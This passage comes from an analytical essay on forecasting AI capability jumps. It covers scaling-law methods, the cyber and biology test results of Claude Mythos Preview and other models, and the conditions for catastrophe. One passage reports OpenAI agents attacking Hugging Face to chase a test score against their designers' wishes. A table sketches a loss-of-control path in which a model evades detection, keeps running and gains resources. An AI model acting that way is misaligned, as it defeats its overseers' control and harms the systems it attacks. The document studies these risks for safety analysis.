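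But the forecast starts from the new model's scores on other tests, so somebody has to train the model first. When Ruan and colleagues used compute alone to predict performance across model families, their predictions were much worse. A developer could estimate its own family's efficiency from smaller models, but a new training method might change that efficiency. The weaker models must also do at least slightly better than chance on the task.

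In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the best results that developers get from a given amount of pretraining compute. They used data on about 7,000 models, most of them trained further after pretraining. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of models would not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 54 percent on a hard maths test and 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

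Zhang and colleagues then fitted the ceilings to models from one period and checked whether about 98 percent of the next period's models stayed below them. On four of six tests, the share was within two percentage points of that target. On the hard maths test, too many newer models scored above the ceiling, which kept rising over time. They compared models only at levels of compute found in both periods, so the check measures how long a ceiling lasts, not whether anyone could predict how a bigger model would perform. The maths result gives some support to premise 1, because the models did better than forecast without using more pretraining compute.

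### Abilities that small models do not show yet

None of this is much use when every model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to make an ability show up early. Fine-tuning a model means training it further, in this case on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model can often do a task that otherwise only a stronger model could do from a prompt, and with more examples, even weaker models can manage it. Snell and colleagues fitted this pattern with two equations:

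score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

L is the model's pretraining loss, and B is the score it would get by guessing. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears. Once the loss falls below E(D), the score rises at a rate A. After fitting the equations, the researchers reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

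They fitted the equations to partly trained copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the more advanced copies to see how early the forecast would still work. On an exam covering 57 subjects, it worked with 4.3 times less compute than a model needs to gain the ability. The figure was 3.9 times for grade-school maths, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for common sense. Compute is growing about fivefold a year, so these gaps amount to between 5 and 11 months of notice.

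A harder case was a set of programming problems that the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of the time. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against. They also warned that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

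Dangerous skills pose a further difficulty because the developer would have to collect examples of the skill and train a model on them. Nobody knows whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or brings out one that is already there. If the ability is already there, the small model has it in the sense that matters for misuse, and someone who can fine-tune that model doesn't need to wait for a larger one.

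Another approach is to make the task easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the model part of a worked solution, for example with half of the words blanked out, so that even small models get some problems right. They then fit the score to compute and the amount of help together:

score ≈ σ(β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve, H is the amount of help, and the full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Setting H to zero gives the forecast of a large model's unaided score. The idea is that help can stand in for compute. If one unit of help raises scores as much as multiplying compute by ten, a small model with three units of help should do about as well as a model with a thousand times its compute and no help.

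Their best result is for Delphi, a public series of pretrained models. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they forecast the grade-school maths score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points of the true 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary curves could also be much too high. For one family, the curve predicted nearly 100 percent on a maths contest when the true score was 12 percent.

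This is a large improvement, but there are reasons for caution. In the Delphi forecast, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped choose each word of the small model's answer. A developer at the frontier may have no stronger model, and there is no worked solution for a task that nobody has done. The forecasts also needed several training runs at each size. With the original set of runs, which included only one run at most sizes, the average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded any series in which every model scored zero from their main results, so those results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. They also forecast only models that already existed.

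In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read an expert's solution and measured how well they predicted each word. A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step once it has read the steps before it. They used such measures to predict scores later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. They also predicted how 18 finished reasoning models would rank on six difficult tests. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual one, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text. A developer can't determine from such a ranking whether even the best model can do the task.

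| Method | How far ahead, in compute | In months, at fivefold growth a year | Error | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | 6.7 times | 14 | 2.0 points on average | Small models that beat chance |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times | 5 to 11 | Within 0.1 in loss | Training examples of the task |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | 18 times | 22 | About half that of other methods | Expert solutions |
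| Hints, Delphi series (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | 51 | Within 3 points | Worked solutions and a stronger model |

The months are only a rough guide, because the researchers worked with models far smaller than the frontier ones of their time.

### Dangerous capabilities and reinforcement learning

None of these studies forecast a dangerous capability. Snell et al. and van Adrichem et al. give safety as one reason for their work, but van Adrichem et al. state that they did not try hints on safety tests. The agent tests that Ruan et al. used come closest, but they measure general skills.

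Dangerous tasks are also likely to be harder to forecast than school maths, because they often have many steps and worked solutions may be scarce or secret. Testing is expensive too. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, the 3,000 attempts needed for a good chance of detecting a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost $9 million to $15 million for each model.

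These studies also did not predict how much a model would gain from ten times more reinforcement learning. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to pretraining, and they warn that later training can change the scores. Zhang and colleagues and Patel and colleagues included models with extensive later training, but they measured those models after developers had finished them. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast large post-trained models from smaller ones in the same family, which depends on the developer post-training all the sizes in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* found that developers get more and more of their gains from training after pretraining, so the lack of such predictions is a serious limitation.

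### The record of human forecasters

People can consider things that these curves leave out, such as a promising new training method. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI specialists and for superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier contests. In 2025, it compared their forecasts with what had happened.

Both groups had expected slower progress. The specialists gave a 21 percent chance to the score that models reached on a maths test, 25 percent to their score on the exam covering 57 subjects, and 44 percent to their score on a test of reading long texts. The superforecasters gave 9, 7 and 20 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this about a 9 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters about 2 percent.

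The institute also asked biosecurity specialists when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but further testing suggested that a model had already done it by April 2025. This forecasting error is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the others, although doing well on a written test requires much less than building a working weapon.

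Forecasters who expected very fast progress have overestimated its pace. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, though most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

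The forecasts erred in both directions. The institute's panels predicted slower progress than occurred, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress. The ordinary scaling curves were too low for Delphi and far too high for another family. Fewer of these misses are independent than it seems, because a single mistake about the general pace of AI would affect the answers on every test. Expecting too much may waste effort on early preparation, but the low forecasts matter more for premise 1 because they leave people surprised.

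### What a forecast would have to show

Taken literally, premise 1 is true if even one more capability appears that nobody forecast, so it is very hard to refute. A more useful question is how often serious forecasts miss important capabilities. Measuring this would require a developer to publish a forecast before training starts and outsiders to score it afterwards. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in advance, but to make a prediction they needed each finished model's results on other tests.

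The forecast would name the tasks, including dangerous ones on which current models score no better than chance, and give a range for each score. It would also state the planned compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, the tools the model will have and the number of attempts. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and the developer is 90 percent confident in each range. About two results should fall outside their ranges. If the developer's confidence were justified and the misses were independent, six or more would do so only about 1 percent of the time. In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, because one better training method could raise many scores at once. Judging the forecasts fairly would therefore take several generations of models.

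Premise 1 would look weaker if about nine in ten results kept falling inside the forecast ranges, including results on tasks where earlier models had scored at chance. The ranges would have to be narrower than those from simply extrapolating past scores, because a range from 0 to 100 percent always contains the result. Outside testers would also need to have had time to look for abilities not on the list and to have found few important ones.

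Premise 1 would gain support if results repeatedly exceeded the forecast ranges, or if the testers kept finding serious abilities that nobody had listed. Results below the ranges would show that the forecasts were poor, but they wouldn't support the premise, which is about abilities that nobody forecast.

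## Degree: how large an unexpected jump is

A forecast can be wrong by a week or by several years. The second premise, that some unforecast capabilities will cross a harm threshold, depends on how large these errors are compared with the distance left to the threshold. Both the errors and the distance are difficult to measure.

### Measuring a jump

If the last model was on the earlier trend, one can calculate the size of a jump in months:

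jump = (new score − last score) / earlier rate − time since the last score

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), a study of sudden advances in past technologies, measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous rate of progress would predict. In its example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now reaches 800 units. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

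When measuring a jump, people can easily forget to subtract the progress that would have happened anyway. If an AI model makes six months of progress in two months, the jump is four months.

The earlier rate depends on which scores one uses, when the trend starts and which models one includes. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much these choices matter. Anthropic measured the model's general ability with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models' scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then compared the slopes.

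With the break at the model Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second increase is so large partly because the later line is based on only two models, released two months apart.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows two ways to convert these results into months. On the graph, the score rose from about 153 to 161 between the two models, which would have taken about six months at the old pace. The steeper slope implies 8.6 months instead. After subtracting the two months that actually passed, the same model's jump on the same index is either about 4 or 6.6 months, depending on the method.

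The jump may vanish altogether when the model is compared with other companies' models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public version of the index. He suspects that Anthropic's version contains more programming tasks and more tasks that take many steps. But a reader pointed out under his post that the outside estimates were made by converting Anthropic's scores to the public scale. If so, the choice of benchmarks can't explain the difference, and the more likely reason is that the public trend includes models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's earlier trend but close to the industry's. The conversion may also contain errors, because at least one older model's converted score doesn't match its public one.

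Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Most of the tests in its index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the score imprecise. Commentators who converted the score into other units got different results. Todd estimated that the model had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 40 hours, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the task length at 87 hours.

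### Why the margin matters

Suppose again that the margin is 12 months. A 7-month jump leaves a margin of 5 months, while a 13-month jump crosses the threshold. If the margin were five years, neither jump would come close to the threshold, and if it were one month, both would cross it.

When a jump falls short of the threshold, the time left before a model reaches it depends on how capable the next models are. They may return to the earlier trend, which would make the jump a one-off. Progress may also continue at the old pace from the new level, or it may speed up.

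| After a 7-month jump, with a margin of 12 months | Time until a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Later models return to the old line | 12 months |
| Progress continues at the old pace from the new level | 5 months |
| Progress continues 1.86 times as fast | 2.7 months |
| Progress continues 4.3 times as fast | 1.2 months |

In the first case, the threshold is reached no sooner than it would have been without the jump. In the last, more than ten months of preparation time are lost. We can't tell from a single release which of these has happened, because it is only one data point. But a 13-month jump crosses the threshold immediately, whatever happens afterwards.

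The jump and the margin must also be measured using the same pace of progress, which is a problem in cybersecurity because estimates of that pace keep changing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the security tasks that models can do, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 estimated that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the newer figure is for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, with a limit on how much text they can process.

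If a threshold is three doublings away and a new model jumps two, one doubling remains at either pace. At the slower pace, the three-doubling margin is 24 months and the two-doubling jump is 16. At the faster pace, the margin is about 14 months and the jump about 9. Someone who compared the 16-month jump from an old report with the 14-month margin from a new one would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

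### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

Anthropic's main claim about Mythos Preview was that it had become much better at breaking into software, which is why the company gave it only to selected partners. To break in, an attacker has to discover a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The evidence for a jump is much stronger for writing exploits than for discovering vulnerabilities.

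*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs a website's code, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers also had models look for crashes at about 7,000 points in open-source programs, and graded each crash from 1 to 5 by severity. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

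The Firefox result is narrower than it sounds. According to Anthropic's system card, the test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It could exploit four different flaws in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Other researchers have since produced harder tests. In *ExploitBench*, models receive 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google Chrome. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard set-up, though one did so twice with special software. On *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 15 times. Cheng and colleagues work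 at Anthropic, which ran the trials of its own models, but the academics who built *ExploitBench* checked the results and transcripts.

Even here, the size of the jump depends on the measure. On another test in the same report, models steal simulated money from 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next best model. Among Anthropic's recent models, the total had been doubling every 0.7 months, so a 75 percent lead equals less than a month of progress at that rate. The test probably understates the jump, because Mythos Preview broke into all 12 contracts and had little room to do better.

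Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 2 to 3 months ahead. If the margin before the threshold were 12 months, the best estimate for Mythos Preview would leave 5 months, but the interval ranges from a jump that would leave 9 months to one that would cross the threshold.

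Epoch AI explains why some people had thought the two models were about equally capable. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the early one was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on several of the benchmarks used to compare the models were also near the maximum, where a large difference in skill produces only a small difference in score.

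### The 32-step attack

In the simulated attack discussed earlier, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

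Judged by complete attacks, Mythos Preview seems to have an ability that Opus 4.6 lacks, since Opus 4.6 never finished one. The average number of steps shows a smaller difference, an increase of 38 percent. With only ten attempts per model, chance could also explain much of the difference in complete attacks. If the two models were equally good and 3 of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The best evidence for a real improvement is that Mythos Preview also did better on the step counts and the other security tests.

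The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, poorly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but can't say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. If reaching the harm threshold for a given catastrophe requires getting past strong defences, finishing this simulation shows that models have improved, but not how close they are to that threshold.

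The results also depend on how much computation the model can use. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. An attacker who could pay for more computation might therefore get further with the same model.

Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the machinery. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version finished all of AISI's simulations. According to Epoch AI, this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish the 32-step attack.

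### What the rise in discovered flaws shows

Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations that make software and found that the number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos Preview had also found some very old flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

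But the organisations were also searching much harder. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million of free use of the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. A larger search can find more flaws even if the model is no more skilled. To separate skill from spending, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and programs to search.

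Some evidence suggests that older models would have done well. The startup AISLE claims that even some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. This test is weaker than it seems, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more informative. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. This suggests that little was left to find, and even a much better model might find little in code that people have checked so thoroughly.

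Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its clearest advantages are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. These advantages still matter in practice because people have to check each report. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

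### Why the jump happened

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these security skills, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. This is plausible, because finding and fixing bugs is a normal part of programming, and someone who understands a flaw well enough to fix it already knows part of what is needed to exploit it. The Decoder reports that AISI also sees attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress.

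The main rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning very well, because a program can check whether an attack worked and there is a vast amount of free software to practise on. The gains were also larger in security and programming than in most other areas. But this explanation is a conjecture by people without inside information, and it contradicts what Anthropic says. GPT-5.5 has similar skills, which could mean either that general progress produces them or that both companies trained for them.

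Mythos Preview may also be a larger model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives its price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Todd notes that this is about five times the price of Anthropic's earlier model and takes it as a sign that Mythos Preview is about five times as large. Price is only weak evidence of size, because a company can charge more for a better product. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that training took about 10^27 FLOP. That would roughly match the industry's long-term trend, though it could still be an unusually large increase for Anthropic.

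An unusually large model can be a jump ahead of the trend over time and still fit the scaling laws. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year and a company trains its next model with 25 times as much as its last, it gets two years of the usual growth in compute at once. People who extrapolate from release dates will see a jump, but those who know how much compute the company used might not. Todd adds that such a jump only brings future progress forward, because the company can't keep increasing compute at that rate.

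He also suggests that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. This would explain why the general score was far above Anthropic's earlier trend but near the industry's. It doesn't explain the security results, where Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5. Chance may explain part of the remaining lead, since any single model can score above the trend.

Faster research is another possible explanation for a jump. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they credited human research done without much help from AI. The public can't check this account because the company has kept the details private, though it shared more of them with outside reviewers. Better methods can also produce a jump without extra compute, which would make the jump harder to predict from a scaling curve.

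A surprise from scaling is a capability that came from training a bigger model and that nobody forecast. Only some of these explanations would make the jump a surprise of this kind. The larger-model explanation fits best. Anthropic's by-product explanation also fits, to the extent that the general improvement came from scale rather than new methods. Direct training doesn't fit, because the company would have been aiming for the skill, even if the result surprised everyone else. Catching up and faster research don't fit either, because they are about one company's position and the pace of progress.

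The explanations can be combined, and I think it most likely that greater scale and better training in programming happened to make the model much better at writing exploits. People already knew that models were getting better at hacking, and AISI had twice estimated how quickly, but nobody forecast how large the jump would be. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded AISI's projections.

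### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, studied how common large jumps were in earlier technologies (AI Impacts, 2019). Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused one. They completed case studies in 21 areas, including bridges, explosives and ships, and examined 38 trends. They called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it equaled more. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to lie well outside it.

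The researchers found 63 events that caused a jump of at least ten years, but only 10 that caused a large, robust one. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust jump. That percentage is best read as an upper limit, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Neither of the researchers' AI cases contained a jump of ten years. The best chess programs improved without one between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, didn't produce one either, although they had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

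The ten-year standard is too high to be much use for AI today. A 7-month jump would fall far short of it, but if the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, 7 months of progress almost triples that length. In a slow field such as shipbuilding, 7 months of progress would be barely noticeable. The study can still offer evidence about how jumps happen and whether they matter.

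*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress can cause a sudden jump. Aeroplanes got faster and could fly further each year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When two pilots made the crossing in 1919, their plane was already about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the record at once. The 32-step attack can also produce a jump this way, because a model has to get through every step.

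Grace thinks an observer could have predicted one such jump, in the speed at which a country could send a weapon across the Atlantic. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than planes could have worked out that this speed would jump once rockets could cross the ocean. This is encouraging for forecasters only if they know what is holding the technology back.

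A jump's size is also a poor guide to its importance. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it was a commercial failure. The estimated size of the jump depends heavily on how ship sizes were growing beforehand. Grace's team put the ship about 400 years ahead of the trend if growth had been steady, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was accelerating, as the data on warships suggest.

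Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. That jump crossed an important threshold because one aircraft could now destroy a city. Penicillin changed medicine but didn't produce a ten-year jump in the trend of US syphilis deaths. A technology can be very important without producing a jump, or the reverse.

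### What would show that jumps are growing relative to margins

The useful figure is the jump divided by the margin. A ratio of 1 or more means that the new model has reached the threshold. Because the margin shrinks as models improve, the ratio can rise, and the next jump can become more dangerous, even if jumps stay the same size. If every new model jumps by 4 months while the margin falls from 24 months to 12 and then to 6, the ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.33 to 0.67.

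The evidence up to June 2026 does not show that jumps are growing. Epoch AI's intervals for GPT-5.5 (1 to 5 months) and Mythos Preview (3 to 13 months) overlap. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend on Anthropic's general index. Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on security tests. Its success rate on one set of complete attacks was 36.7 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview.

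To measure a change, researchers would need to choose the index, the starting date and the models before each release. Otherwise they could pick whichever trend made the jump look largest or smallest. They should also calculate how far each earlier model was above the trend, using only the data available at the time. Anthropic ran a similar check to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears.

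They would also need an estimate of the margin, which nobody has for cyberattacks. Today's simulations have no defenders, so finishing one doesn't show how close a model is to being able to carry out a catastrophic attack. AISI plans to build simulations with monitoring and active responses. Researchers could define the threshold as, say, completing half of all attempts against a well-defended power company's network, then record how many steps models complete and how much human help the models need as they approach it. The threshold would move as defences improved, so researchers would have to measure the margin again for each release.

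Premise 2 would gain support if the ratio rose over perhaps five major releases from more than one company, and the jumps grew by more than the uncertainty in measuring them. The support would be stronger if this pattern appeared in both general and security scores. The premise would lose support if new models kept scoring close to the trend, or if better defences raised the threshold faster than models approached it.

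## What a capability must add before catastrophe is possible

A model that crosses a harm threshold makes a catastrophe feasible, but four more conditions have to hold before one happens. Someone has to try to cause it, or the model itself has to have a propensity to do so. The attacker needs materials, equipment or a way into the right computer systems. Every remaining stage of the plan has to work, and the defences have to fail. In symbols,

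P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(access) × P(remaining stages succeed) × P(defences fail)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

The harm threshold also depends partly on these conditions. A trained biologist with a laboratory needs much less help from a model than a beginner working in a garage, so a model can be past the threshold for the biologist but not for the beginner.

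The chance of completing every stage is the product of the chances of completing each one, as in the 32-step network attack. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that someone with a 50 percent chance of completing each of seven steps has less than a 1 percent chance of completing them all. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person's odds stay extremely low even if AI helps with some of the steps.

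The arithmetic is right but less reassuring than it looks, because doubling the chance of success at any one step doubles the chance for the whole plan, however hard the other steps are. Unnoticed retries would also raise the plan's chance of success, from 0.8 to 39 percent with three tries at each of the seven steps.

The number of people who attempt a catastrophe matters as much as their odds of success. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give the skill to people who already have the motive. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a pandemic and 1 in 1,000 of them has the ability. If a model raises that share to 1 in 50, the number of people with both the motive and the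 ability rises from 1 to 20.

### Biology, cyberattack and loss of control

| Condition | Biological weapon | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person or group that wants mass death | Criminals, a state, or a model that oversteps its task | The model itself |
| Access | An organism or its DNA, a laboratory, equipment | A computer and a way into the target's network | Computing power, and permissions that people grant or fail to guard |
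| Remaining stages | Mostly physical and slow | Mostly digital and cheap to repeat | Avoid detection, keep running, gain resources |
| Defences | Checks on DNA orders, police work, vaccines | Software updates, monitoring, backups | Monitoring, limits on access, shutdown |
| The model crosses the harm threshold when | Its help makes a mass-casualty weapon feasible for someone who would use it | Its help makes it feasible to disable vital systems for longer than people can cope | People can no longer reliably stop or correct it |

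In biology, the threshold depends heavily on the number of deaths considered. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposed standard for tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, covers attacks with at least 100 casualties. An attack with 100 casualties would be far smaller than a pandemic, so a model could cross this threshold and still be well short of the one for catastrophe.

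A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and an attacker can copy a working program in seconds, but turning access into lasting damage is difficult. Mythos Preview took over one company's network in a simulation without defenders, which falls far short of keeping a country's power off for weeks while engineers try to restore it. To do that, an attacker would have to disable many different systems, or find one that all the others depend on.

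Loss of control differs from both because it needs no human attacker. It does require an AI with a bad propensity, and models have already shown some. Mother Jones describes the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as a prominent case of models putting a high test score ahead of their designers' wishes. That is still far from seeking lasting control. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also reports that, as of October 2026, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself.

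### Beginners in a laboratory

Biology has the best evidence on whether a model's test scores translate into practical help. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Answering such questions is different from helping a beginner do the work.

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence was keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants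 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. Even this difference could be due to chance, although the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models may have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

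The trial couldn't settle whether models help people complete the core sequence because so few people finished it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Given the actual rate among people without models, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes completing the sequence as its most demanding measure in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The models seemed to help on less demanding measures. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models succeeded.

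The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and the participants didn't have to carry out the whole project or spread a disease. In other ways, the trial may understate the danger. The participants could work only four hours a day and couldn't study at home, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

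The help is much greater for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. The models often did better still alone. On one virology test, experts scored 22 percent on average, beginners with models 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

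One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. A cook can read how to fold egg whites and still flatten them. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's records of the DNA assembly task and found that bad advice was also to blame. Of the 60 people with access to models who had asked for materials, 56 seemed to have chosen correctly, yet only 12 finished the task, which made it look as if most had failed in the lab work itself.

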